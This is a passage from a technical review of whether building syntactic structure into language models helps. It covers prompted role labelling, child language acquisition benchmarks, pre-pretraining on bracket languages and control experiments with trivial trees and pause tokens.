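The size of the gain is uncertain. The precision and recall printed for the prompt without hints, 46.58 and 35.58, give an F1 of about 40.3 rather than the reported 42.17, so the true gain may be four points instead of two. The parse may not account for all of the gain, because the second prompt also contains a rule against splitting protected phrases. Testing a prompt with that rule but deliberately wrong phrases would help separate the two effects.

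Either way, the prompted model scored far below small models trained for the task. Youm and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which has about a thousandth as many parameters, and it scored 86.15. RoBERTa reached 87.07 and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, 87.49. None of the three was given a parse. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the large model had to find the verbs itself, while the trained models were given the verb to analyse. The large model also had to return exactly one label for each word, and a single miscounted word can shift all the labels after it. But these disadvantages are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. For a builder with annotated examples of role labelling, training a small model is the better choice.

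The paper also reports that its new BERT system is ten times as fast as AllenNLP, an older toolkit whose developers stopped adding features in 2022. This speed-up is unrelated to prompts or parses. The new system splits each sentence into tokens once and reuses the result for every verb, whereas AllenNLP splits it again for each verb. The new system labelled 11,289 sentences in about 1.3 minutes, compared with 13.2 for AllenNLP, but was slightly less accurate (86.15 against 86.72). The more accurate RoBERTa and DeBERTa versions took 5.4 and 7.6 minutes, so they were only about twice as fast as AllenNLP.

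Youm and colleagues also used parses to repair the BERT system's output. If the system gives the same role to two adjacent stretches of text, such as "a long section" and "of road", the parse can show that they form one phrase, and a program can merge them. The researchers examined 18,539 words that AllenNLP had labelled correctly and their own system had not. The program could repair 498 of these, or 2.7%, and it flagged another 5% for a person to review. The other 92% showed no such pattern, so the parse did not help find them.

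A builder without a parser might ask the language model to write the parse as well. Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026) tested this in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two open-weight models. Without examples in the prompt, all four parsed less accurately than a dedicated Arabic parser, and the open-weight models were far less accurate than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. This gap is another reason not to assume that gpt-oss-120b's score for role labelling holds for stronger models.

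The same study shows how small errors build up even within a word. Describing an Arabic word fully takes 14 grammatical features, such as gender, number and case. Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 92.6 F1 on individual features, but got all 14 right for only 48.4% of words, compared with 96.2% for a dedicated tagger.

Examples in the prompt helped a lot, especially when they resembled the sentence to be parsed. For Qwen3, the better of the open-weight models, one randomly chosen example raised the share of words with the right head and label by 17.4 points, and one example with similar spelling raised it by 32.6. With enough well-chosen examples, the strongest models came close to the dedicated parser. But Adel and colleagues drew those examples from a treebank of 9,397 annotated sentences, and a developer with such a treebank can use it to train a dedicated parser that needs much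 less compute to run.

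## Using structure to train on little text

The strongest argument for building in grammar is that it can make up for a lack of text. A correct prior should help most where evidence is scarce, as with a rare construction or a language with few written texts. Children show that learning from much less text is possible. Language models need 100,000 to a million times as much data as people to reach human-level performance, according to *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025).

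### The poverty of the stimulus argument

Linguists have long treated children's success as evidence for inborn grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited and noisy, and does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule all the same.
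4. It is hard to see how a learner with only general learning abilities could do this.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to the correct rule.

The classic example is question formation, the task that McCoy and colleagues gave their networks. To rule out the idea that questions are formed by moving the first auxiliary to the front, a child needs to hear a question such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", but fewer than one in a thousand sentences addressed to children are of this type. Adults also rarely explain which questions would be wrong. Yet children mostly get such questions right from about the age of four and a half.

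The second and fifth steps are the most open to doubt. The second is persuasive if only direct evidence counts, meaning sentences that display the rule. But other constructions may provide indirect evidence, as they seem to have done for Ahuja and colleagues' transformers. The fifth assumes that the necessary biases are specific to language, although a general preference for simple solutions might be enough.

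If a neural network with no built-in grammar learns a grammatical rule from about as many words as a child hears, without direct evidence for the rule, then built-in grammar is not necessary for learning it. If the network fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the network differs from a child in many ways besides any built-in grammar.

### A test at the scale of childhood

PoSH-Bench, the benchmark that *A Unified Assessment* introduced in 2026, covers four phenomena that linguists have used in this argument:

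| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation: the main clause's auxiliary moves | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands: question words cannot come from inside certain phrases | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding: "herself" refers to someone in its own clause | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
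| *Wanna*: "want to" cannot always contract | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

In the last example, "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine, but speakers do not contract "want to" to "wanna" when "who" is the person who laughs. The benchmark has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine subtypes, all made from common words. GPT-5.4 chose the grammatical sentence in more than 90% of pairs for every subtype.

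Estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five range from 6 to 60 million. The researchers therefore built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, plus one of 100 million to represent early adolescence. About three quarters of each smaller set is transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children, and the rest is simple written text. The largest set is mostly written text.

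For the three smaller sizes, the researchers also made versions without direct evidence. A program removed questions whose subject contains a relative clause (0.22% of sentences) and sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns come before a word like "herself" (0.067%). The researchers did not filter for the other two phenomena because they identified no direct evidence for them. When they checked a thousand of the remaining candidate sentences for each filter, they found that the question filter had missed none and the binding filter had missed six.

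They trained a transformer with GPT-2's architecture three times on each set. They also trained a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences and cannot represent phrases. Random guessing would score 50%.

| | 5-gram, 10M words, direct evidence removed | Transformer, 10M words, direct evidence removed | Transformer, 10M words, direct evidence kept | Transformer, 100M words, direct evidence kept |
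|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 60.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 81.5 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 73.1 |
| *Wanna* | 77.4 | 77.7 | 64.9 | 92.1 |
| Average | 60.4 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 74.7 |

The transformers scored significantly above chance on all four phenomena after training on 10 million words with no direct evidence. *A Unified Assessment* takes this as a challenge to the idea that the input is too poor to learn from without inborn constraints. But the 5-gram model, which only counts word sequences, came within about three points of the transformer's average and beat it on questions, so a score somewhat above 50% is weak evidence that a model has learned a structural rule.

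The better evidence comes from binding, where the transformers trained on 50 million words scored 65.1% without direct evidence and 62.1% with it, so they learned something about binding from other sentences. Removing direct evidence also made little difference to the scores on questions, but those were so close to chance that they could not have fallen much.

More text improved scores on three of the phenomena but not on question formation, where scores at 100 million words were no longer distinguishable from guessing. The released GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on questions, so the design can learn them when given far more text than a child hears.

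The children's scores below come from earlier studies that asked children to produce sentences or act them out. These tasks differ from comparing probabilities, so only the general trend is comparable. In a complex noun phrase island, the question word comes from inside a clause that modifies a noun, as in the ungrammatical "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?"

| | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 10M words, direct evidence removed | Transformer, 100M words |
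|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands like "after seeing Jack" | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 73.5% | 94.3% |
| Complex noun phrase islands | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) | 37.4% | 65.4% |
| Question formation | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) | 52.8% | 73.1% |

Children improve sharply on all but the first of these within a year or two, while the transformers remain well behind after 100 million words. Something other than the amount of text must explain the difference. It could be a grammatical prior, but it could also be that children see what people are talking about and have reasons to understand them.

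### Three biases at ten million words

If a missing prior were the explanation, supplying one should narrow the gap. The researchers tried three biases on the 10-million-word set: a short first stage of training on brackets, Tree-Planted Transformers' penalty based on dependency parses, and a memory bias. The memory bias imitates a young child's short working memory by lowering attention to distant words:

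score(i, j) = ordinary score − rᵗ × (i − j)

Here i − j is the distance between the two positions, t counts passes through the training text, and r is 0.6. The penalty shrinks by 40% with each pass, so by the tenth and last pass it has about a hundredth of its initial strength. The idea is that a learner limited at first to nearby words will learn small phrases before whole sentences.

On BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar, training with parses gave the best scores, and the memory bias came second. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and did not follow a consistent order. Parses helped with questions and binding, and brackets combined with the memory bias helped with islands, but no bias helped with everything.

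This may be partly because a parse records the links a sentence has, whereas an island is a link that English forbids. A model trained on parses still has to infer the prohibition from the absence of such links. *A Unified Assessment* suggests that learners may need several biases working together, and notes that it tested only one version of each bias, with fixed settings. Its models were also small, with about 30 million parameters.

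Parses did well on the broad tests, but the model that used them drew on more data than its 10 million words. The parses came from spaCy, a software toolkit whose English parser learned from sentences annotated by people. This hardly matters to someone building an English model, because the parser already exists, but it matters a lot for a language that has no treebank, or collection of such annotated sentences.

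### Training on brackets before text

The bracket method, which researchers call pre-pretraining, avoids this problem because it needs no parser. A program generates strings without words from an artificial language, and the network learns to predict them. Ordinary training on text then starts from the resulting parameters instead of random ones. Researchers hope that matching a closing bracket to an opening one far back in the string prepares the network to match a verb with a distant subject.

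In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) compared four artificial languages. In the first, brackets are properly nested, as in ([{}]). In the second, they may cross, as in ([{])}, but the distances between matching brackets have the same distribution as in the first. The third repeats each block of ten random symbols, and the fourth is purely random. They trained networks of GPT-2's size, each on about a billion tokens of one of these languages and then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque.

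In all three human languages, crossing brackets gave the lowest perplexity, followed by nested brackets, repetition and random symbols. Replacing just 1% of the nested brackets with crossing ones improved perplexity by five points on average. This is some evidence against the view that a model needs a bias towards phrases within phrases, since the best preparation broke the nesting. Even among random sequences, those with a few very common symbols and many rare ones, as in human vocabularies, were better preparation than those whose symbols were all equally common.

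Torstensson and Holmström (2025), in *A Grammar-Based Method for Instilling Empirical Dependency Structure in LLMs*, tried to improve on this by imitating real grammar more closely. They counted how often sentences of each length occur in an English treebank, and how often each pair of positions in a sentence of a given length has a dependency link. Their generator samples a length and then links according to these frequencies, and gives both ends of each link the same random number.

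Starting with the new language gave much worse results than skipping the first stage. After training on 103 million tokens of English, the model without a first stage had a perplexity of 36.0. The model that started with mostly nested brackets, 10% of them crossing, had 69.7, and the one that started with the new language had 261.6.

### Random sequences or no first stage

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky did not test a randomly initialised network that went straight to human text. Their results rank the artificial languages but cannot show that pretraining on any of them is better than no pretraining. If pretraining on random symbols does harm, pretraining on brackets could give better results than that and still be worse than no pretraining.

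Hu and colleagues included both comparisons, along with a first stage of additional real text. They trained models with 160 million parameters on about 665 million tokens of web text. For each artificial language, they report the first-stage length that worked best. Lower loss is better.

| First stage | Prediction loss on web text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0 |
| Additional web text | 3.754 | 71.0 |
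| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2 |
| A sequence and its exact copy | 3.792 | 71.4 |
| Nested brackets, one type | 3.760 | 71.7 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | 3.743 | 71.9 |
| Crossing brackets, 64 types | 3.741 | 71.8 |

Training first on random numbers did harm, as suspected, while training first on brackets helped a little. The gain on BLiMP is under one point, and the scores of the models without a first stage had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the effect on grammar is uncertain. The saving in text looks more impressive. A one-billion-parameter model trained first on crossing brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the loss that a model without that stage reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%.

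The choice of baseline explains how Papadimitriou and Jurafsky could get an encouraging result from a method that Torstensson and Holmström found harmful. It does not explain why Hu and colleagues found a benefit, since they, like Torstensson and Holmström, compared against a model trained without the first stage. Two other differences between the studies probably matter more.

The length of the first training stage differs greatly between studies. Hu and colleagues used about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, roughly a twentieth as much as the real text, and found that much longer first stages made the model worse. Torstensson and Holmström generated a billion artificial tokens, nearly ten times the size of their English corpus.

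The other possible explanation is vocabulary. Torstensson and Holmström's network learned vectors for 500 numbers and then needed vectors for 50,257 English tokens. They filled the new list by drawing at random from the old one, so on average about a hundred unrelated English tokens began with the same vector. Hu and colleagues transferred their parameters directly. Torstensson and Holmström suspect that the random draw set their models back, but they did not vary it or the length of the first stage, so the explanation remains a guess.

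Their new language is also flawed because each position can have only one partner, whereas a head in a real tree can have several dependents. In the UD tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "table" has four links, and the generator could keep only one of them. The generator also draws links independently, so it can combine links that never occur together in a real sentence.

Whole trees seem to work better. In *Dependency-Based and Constituency-Based Inductive Biases for BabyLM*, Ju, Bu and colleagues parsed Wikipedia automatically, deleted the words and trained networks on the remaining structure, then on 100 million words of English. The model trained first on constituency brackets scored 70.3% on BLiMP, and the one trained first on pairs of numbers representing dependency links scored 70.7%. Artificial nested brackets gave 69.0% and random numbers 66.5%. Real structure had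 a small advantage over invented structure, but this experiment, too, did not include a model trained only on the English text.

| | Compared with random sequences | Compared with no first stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Jurafsky | Yes | No | Brackets better than random |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Brackets better than nothing, random worse |
| Torstensson and Holmström | No | Yes | Both artificial languages far worse than nothing |
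| Ju and colleagues | Yes | No | Real and invented structure better than random |

### Whether brackets teach grammar

Hu and colleagues argue that training on the brackets gives the model a bias towards hierarchical structure. To support this, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training on English, the model worked better with only those heads than with a random half. This shows that the model still used something it had learned from the brackets, though not necessarily grammar.

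Larger experiments suggest that a first stage of training on crossing brackets mainly teaches models to look things up in earlier text. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models of 500 million, one billion and three billion parameters on four mixtures of text, with and without this stage. It reliably raised average scores on general tasks such as reading comprehension in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, but reliably raised scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, in only one. Predictions of a passage that repeats an earlier list of nouns improved in all 12, reliably in seven.

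Yamaguchi and colleagues then tried other artificial tasks. One was a cellular automaton, a grid of symbols that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. It involves no nesting, but the model has to look up the matching part of the previous grid. At three billion parameters, training on this task raised the general score by 1.2 points, almost as much as training on brackets (1.3). Training on removing duplicates from a list lowered the score by 7.2 points. They think this is because that task only requires tracking whether a symbol has appeared, not where.

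Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, found a similar result when they trained a network on real text first and then gave it a completely new vocabulary. After 30 million words of further training, about 80% of the benefit came from a single induction circuit, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. A hand-built circuit containing no information about any language worked as well as the full first stage. The advantage faded as networks without a first stage developed their own circuit, and by 300 million words the best bracket-trained network was ahead. Bracket training may therefore have a different, longer-lasting benefit.

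The method still saved Yamaguchi and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens of text on one mixture. But the saving does not support the claim that grammar replaces data, because copying and looking things up are useful for almost any kind of text.

### When text really is scarce

Hu and colleagues did not test training with little text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) did so in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, using a model with 336 million parameters. The model predicted new text better when they trained it on brackets or cellular automata before 50 or 100 million tokens of real text. With one billion tokens of real text, the benefit disappeared if the models with and without this first step both started from well-chosen random parameters.

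That condition mattered in a reproduction of an earlier experiment with cellular automata. The first stage improved perplexity by 5.4%. Making the initial word vectors smaller, which requires no artificial data, improved the plain model by 9.0%, and after that change the two models were indistinguishable.

Someone with only 100 million tokens can also train on them more than once. Stern and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, further passes over the real text gave better predictions than training on any of the artificial languages they tried. They also mention a 2026 replication that reproduced Hu and colleagues' gain under the original conditions but did not find it consistently with other model sizes, vocabularies and languages. The gain may therefore not transfer from English to a language with little text.

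### Distilling a Bayesian prior

Pre-pretraining makes a network good at one artificial language, which helps only if some of that skill is useful elsewhere. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) instead train a network to be good at learning new languages.

They start from a Bayesian model, which gives every possible grammar a probability before it sees any data, with simpler grammars more probable. Such a model can learn a pattern from a handful of examples, but searching through grammars becomes impractical with ordinary English. To move the prior into a network, they repeat four steps:

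1. Draw an artificial language at random according to the prior.
2. Let a copy of the network train briefly on a few strings from that language.
3. Measure how well the copy predicts other strings from it.
4. Adjust the original network's starting parameters so that the copy would have done better.

With a single training step for the copy, the adjustment is

θ ← θ − β ∇ L_new(θ − α ∇ L_few(θ))

Here θ stands for the starting parameters, L_few is the loss on the few training strings, L_new is the loss on the other strings, ∇ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and α and β are step sizes. The expression in the outer brackets is the copy after its brief training. Over many languages, θ moves to a point from which a few examples are enough to learn any language that is likely under the prior. Patterns that are unlikely under the prior can still be learned with more data, so the prior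 is soft.

The resulting network learned artificial languages from few examples about as well as the Bayesian model. It could also train on natural English, which the Bayesian model could not handle, but there it did only slightly better than an ordinary network. The method therefore transfers a prior successfully, but the small gain on English suggests that this particular prior, built from simple formal patterns, captures only a little of what makes English hard to learn.

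### Languages with little text

In *Syntactic Inductive Bias in Transformer Language Models*, Gessler and Schneider (2023) trained BERT-style models on Coptic, Maltese, Uyghur, Wolof and Ancient Greek, using methods that bring syntax trees into training. Other researchers had developed these methods mainly for English. Gessler and Schneider expected larger gains than in English because the models had less text to learn from, but the gains were uneven and in most cases surprisingly small.

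The quality of the trees is one likely obstacle. Universal Dependencies now covers more than 150 languages, but many of them have fewer than a thousand annotated words, which is fewer than 50 sentences of 20 words each for training a parser. A parser trained on other languages can fill the gap, but it may make many errors. If errors were independent, a parser with the 67.9% accuracy that Matsuda and colleagues' parser reached on Turkish would get every link right in fewer than one in a thousand 20-word sentences. Penalties that train a model to match such trees would often teach it their mistakes.

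For languages without treebanks, Torstensson and Holmström propose using the rule-based grammars that linguists have written for several languages with few resources. A program could use these grammars to estimate how often words at different distances depend on each other. An artificial language built from the estimates would prepare the network without using up any real text. Their own version failed on English, where they had a large treebank, so the method needs a better generator before it is worth trying on other languages.

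A short first stage of training on ordinary brackets is easier to test, because it requires neither a parser nor a linguist. Its results on English justify an experiment, as long as the builder compares it with a plain model that has well-chosen initial parameters and is trained with several passes over the same text.

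## Measuring whether the gain comes from grammar or from extra computation

A model with built-in structure can beat a plain language model for reasons other than grammar. Writing a tree into the text lengthens it, and a transformer repeats its calculations at every position, so the model does more computation before each word. Networks that build or read trees have extra parameters. An added parsing task or penalty gives the network more to learn, which can stop it from fitting accidental patterns in its training text. If a parser also analyses the test sentences, the model gets information that a plain model has to infer.

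Researchers separate the effect of grammar from that of extra computation by training control models, which keep some of the changes but leave out the grammar. In the table, each dot is a pause token.

| Model | What it does with "The keys vanished" | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tree model | (S (NP The keys NP) (VP vanished VP) S) | – |
| Trivial trees | (The (keys vanished)), by a fixed recipe | Any tree would help |
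| Shuffled symbols | (S VP) The (NP keys S) (VP vanished NP) | The symbols help wherever they stand |
| Pause tokens | The • keys • vanished • | Longer sequences help |
| Larger plain model | The keys vanished, with more layers | Extra parameters help |

Researchers can rule out an alternative explanation for a tree model's gain only if the model beats a control for that explanation, and no single control covers every explanation. For example, the larger plain model that Huang and colleagues trained for comparison with GiLT controlled for extra parameters but not for longer sequences.

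### Ten tasks where trivial trees were enough

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, tested trivial trees in recurrent networks that combine word vectors in pairs, following a tree, until one vector represents the whole sentence. A classifier or text generator then works from that vector alone. Besides a parser's constituency trees, they tried trees that always branch left, trees that always branch right, and balanced trees, which repeatedly split the words in half.

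The table gives scores for seven of their ten tasks, each averaged over five training runs. The scores are accuracy, except in the last three rows, which use BLEU. BLEU measures how many short runs of words or characters a text shares with a reference text.

| Task | No tree | Parser's tree | Balanced | Right-branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 91.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| How are two marked nouns related? | 67.4 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 |
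| Does one sentence follow from another? | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| What kind of conjunction joins two sentences? | 53.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 20.2 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| Translating into Chinese | 21.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.1 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 67.0 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

On the other three tasks, the three kinds of tree scored within 0.3 points of each other. The last two columns of scores show that trees without any syntax do at least as well as syntactic trees. Without those columns, one would conclude that syntax helps with translation and helps a lot with reproducing sentences.

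Extra parameters do not fully explain the gain, because a left-branching network has as many parameters as a balanced one but did worse on most tasks. Shi and colleagues think the distance between a word and the final vector matters more. In a 34-word sentence, the average length in the translation data, a balanced tree puts every word within six steps of the final vector, whereas a left-branching tree puts the first word 33 steps away. When they generated random trees of different depths for three of the tasks, shallower trees generally did better. Right-branching trees keep the first words closest to the final vector, which suits a generator that writes from left to right, because an early mistake spoils the rest.

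Attention can provide the same benefit as trees. When the classifier for related nouns could take a weighted average over all the network's states, the network without a tree scored 72.5 and the four with trees scored 72.1 to 72.5. Averaging gives every word a short route to the result, so the trees no longer helped. Attention did not replace trees in translation or reproduction, which need the whole sentence rather than a few important words. Transformers are built around attention, so this particular benefit of trees should matter less in them.

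Shi and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn some syntax from the tasks themselves, in which case a parser would add little. They do not conclude that parse trees are useless.

### A dummy parse in a translation system

The same thing happened in a transformer. Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019), in *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed*, trained a system on 5.2 million Czech-English sentence pairs. While it learned to translate, they trained one attention head to point from each Czech word to its syntactic head in an automatic parse. Then they repeated the experiment with a dummy parse in which each word's head is the word before it. The plain system scored 36.66 BLEU.

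| Layer containing the trained head | Real parse | Dummy parse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.60 | 38.14 |
| 2 | 38.01 | 38.06 |
| 3 | 37.87 | 37.85 |
| 4 | 37.67 | 37.70 |
| 5 | 37.60 | 37.47 |
| 6 | 37.67 | 37.54 |

From the second layer on, real and dummy parses never differ by more than 0.13 points, and both beat the plain system by about one point. Real parses improved translation no more than dummy ones did, even though the system had learned Czech syntax. Measured against gold parses, its trained attention head found the correct syntactic head for 82.5% of Czech words, not far below a dedicated parser's 86.3%.

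Pham and colleagues offer two explanations but don't decide between them. The dummy parse may help the system keep track of word order, which would explain why it works best in the earliest layers. Or the extra task may constrain attention more generally. Training one head this way made all the heads in its layer concentrate on one or two words, whereas the plain system spreads attention over many. The exception was the real parse in the first layer, which sharpened attention less and did not improve translation.

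In another experiment, Pham and colleagues mixed parsing exercises into the training of a German–Czech system, which lowered its BLEU score from 19.7 to between 17.5 and 17.9. Dummy exercises did more harm on the whole, as counting the words in a sentence gave 17.5 and copying it gave 16.1. The researchers infer that syntax is useful but that its drawbacks for the system outweigh its benefits. However, the gap between parsing and counting words is too small to be strong evidence that syntax helps. The earlier experiment had the reverse result, with real syntax beating the plain system but not the dummy, so a builder needs to compare syntax with both.

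*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) presents the case as a warning. Without the dummy parse, researchers would naturally have concluded that learning to parse greatly improves translation.

### Grammar tests, where trivial trees fail

Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result with language models that write trees into the text and read them with ordinary attention. They trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on newspaper text, using either a parser's constituency trees or trivial ones. The trivial trees are binary, but phrases in a parser's trees can have more than two parts, so the fairest comparison uses the parser's trees in binary form.

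| Trees in the text | Perplexity | SG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 64.1 |
| Parser's trees | 20.0 | 73.1 |
| Parser's trees, binary | 22.7 | 78.1 |
| Left-branching | 21.9 | 54.2 |
| Right-branching | 21.2 | 42.5 |

The trivial trees gave slightly better perplexity than the parser's binary trees but scored 24 to 36 points lower on the syntactic generalization (SG) test. The perplexity difference means little, because a tree built by a fixed rule is much easier to predict than one from the parser. The SG difference is large enough to rule out that any bracketing would work equally well.

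Comparing the parser's trees with trivial trees probably overstates the value of grammar. The trivial trees did worse than no trees at all, so they may be harmful rather than a neutral control. A left-branching tree over ten words opens nine brackets before the first word, so the model has to fix the sentence's length before writing it. The search procedure used for SG also allowed at most three opening brackets in a row, which would have lowered the left-branching model's score if the limit applied to it. The limit can't explain why the right-branching model did even worse, because that model opens one bracket at a time. A safer estimate of what the parser's trees contributed is their lead over the plain model, 9 or 14 points depending on the form of the tree, minus whatever the extra positions contributed.

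The tasks explain much of the disagreement with the earlier studies. A few words usually reveal the topic of a news item or the mood of a review. BLEU counts matching runs of words, so one wrong verb ending barely changes the score. SG tests how words relate, such as which of two nouns a verb agrees with, and a tree that groups words by a recipe doesn't help with that.

The design of the network matters too, but probably less. Yoshida and colleagues trained one attention head towards a tree, much as Pham and colleagues did, but tested the result on SG, where only real parses helped. The benefit of the same technique can therefore come from grammar on one test and from something else on another.

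Zhao and colleagues also found that the model with the parser's trees summarized BBC articles better than the plain model, scoring 20.9 against 18.8 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. They did not try trivial trees on this task, and they point out that the tree model received the article's parse as well as its text. The gain could come from the information in the parse or from the longer input, so it is not yet evidence that the model's knowledge of grammar improves its writing.

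### What pause tokens add

Adding pause tokens tests the effect of length without putting a misleading tree in the text. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced them to give a model more computation. Given K tokens, a transformer computes K vectors in each layer before it predicts the next token. With M pause tokens added, it computes K + M. For example, adding two pauses after each word in "The keys to the cabinet" gives the model 15 positions instead of five before it predicts "are" or "is".

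The pauses carry no information, and they added only 1,024 parameters to a model with one billion. They still improved that model on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points, on finding the answer to a question in a passage. The benefit depended on training with pauses from the start. When Goyal and colleagues introduced them only during fine-tuning, the results were mixed, and arithmetic got worse. Adding pauses to a finished plain model is therefore too weak a control, and the builder has to train a separate model with them.

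Pauses may provide more than extra computation. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a small network learned one set of number sequences and then another. It learned the second set equally well with or without pauses, but its loss on the first set rose to about 6 without them and only about 1.5 with them. Kim and colleagues also used a probe on a language model trained on arithmetic problems, to read each step's answer from the model's internal state at the full stop ending that step. The probe succeeded 28% of the time if a pause had followed the full stop in training and 13% if not. They think that with a pause, the model doesn't have to predict the next word at the full stop, so it can store something more useful there.

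If a tree model and a pause model perform equally well, the builder could have had the same benefit without a parser, but this does not prove that the trees supplied only extra computation. Kim and colleagues got their best results with pauses at the ends of sentences or reasoning steps, so a control with a pause after every word may not be the strongest test of the trees.

### Twelve designs up to a billion parameters

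In October 2026 Wang and colleagues published the largest set of such comparisons. They trained a plain transformer and 11 variants of it. Six variants read linearised trees with ordinary attention. These differ in which symbols mark a phrase, and one of the six has its symbols shuffled. Three other variants use structural attention masks, and two split their attention heads between two kinds of attention. They also trained models with one or two pauses after each token.

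All 12 configurations had versions with 100 million parameters, trained on BBC news, and eight also had versions with 500 million. The table shows the main configurations. With the "loosened mask", the model can still look back at the words of a finished phrase. Summaries are again scored by their overlap with human-written ones.

| Model | BLiMP, 100M | BLiMP, 500M | SG, 100M | SG, 500M | Summaries, 100M | Summaries, 500M |
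|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.8 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 80.9 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| One pause per token | 70.9 | 70.9 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Two pauses per token | 72.6 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Shuffled symbols | 67.8 | – | 76.6 | – | 21.6 | – |
| Trees, one closing symbol | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| Trees, two closing symbols | 81.5 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
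| Trees, full mask | 83.3 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 20.2 | 20.7 |
| Trees, loosened mask | 81.8 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 21.9 | 22.1 |

The full mask helped very little, so a builder who wants trees in the text can keep ordinary attention. Models with the full mask scored about two points higher on BLiMP than the unmasked tree models at the smaller size, but had no lead at the larger one. Their summaries and perplexity were worse than the plain model's at both sizes. Using the full mask in half of the heads and ordinary attention in the rest gave the best perplexity at both sizes (14.5 and 13.8, against 15.4 and 14.0 for the plain model), but the summaries were no better than those of the unmasked tree models.

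How much of the gain comes from extra computation depends on the test. On BLiMP, pauses never added more than two points, while the unmasked trees added at least ten, so longer sequences clearly don't explain the trees' gain there. In the summaries, pauses produced between a quarter and two thirds of the trees' gain. On SG, two pauses per token raised the smaller model's score by seven points, most of the trees' gain, but lowered the larger model's score by almost three.

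The SG scores vary so much that small differences between models mean little. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained some models with 500 million parameters on a version of the BBC corpus with many repeated articles. In that series, the plain model scored 71.1 on SG and the model with one closing symbol scored 63.1, the reverse of their order in the table. The tree model was also ahead on BLiMP in that series, by 76.1 to 64.7. Each of these grammar scores comes from a single training run.

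The model with shuffled symbols provides limited evidence. It was trained on text with symbols scattered among the words but tested on sentences without them, so its poor BLiMP score may reflect this mismatch as well as the missing structure. Shuffling also preserves some grammatical information, because the symbols still show which kinds of phrase a sentence contains. A better test would include shuffled symbols during evaluation too.

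### The gap at one billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained only five models at the largest scale, using about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They tested these models on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions about reading, science and everyday situations. One set, BoolQ, contains yes-or-no questions, each about a passage.

| Model | Average of 11 tasks | Average without BoolQ | BLiMP | SG |
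|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.20 | 52.66 | 79.7 | 88.0 |
| One pause per token | 55.17 | 54.14 | 80.8 | 86.5 |
| Two pauses per token | 55.80 | 55.04 | 80.4 | 86.6 |
| Trees, one closing symbol | 53.56 | 52.53 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Trees, two closing symbols | 55.88 | 54.71 | 81.0 | 89.0 |

The best tree model beat the plain model by 2.68 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant on five of the tasks. A control model with two meaningless pauses per token did just as well. Without that control, the gain could have been credited to grammar. The tree model was significantly better than the pause model on BoolQ, significantly worse at choosing a sensible continuation for a short text, and not clearly different on the other nine tasks. With BoolQ excluded, the pause model's average is slightly higher.

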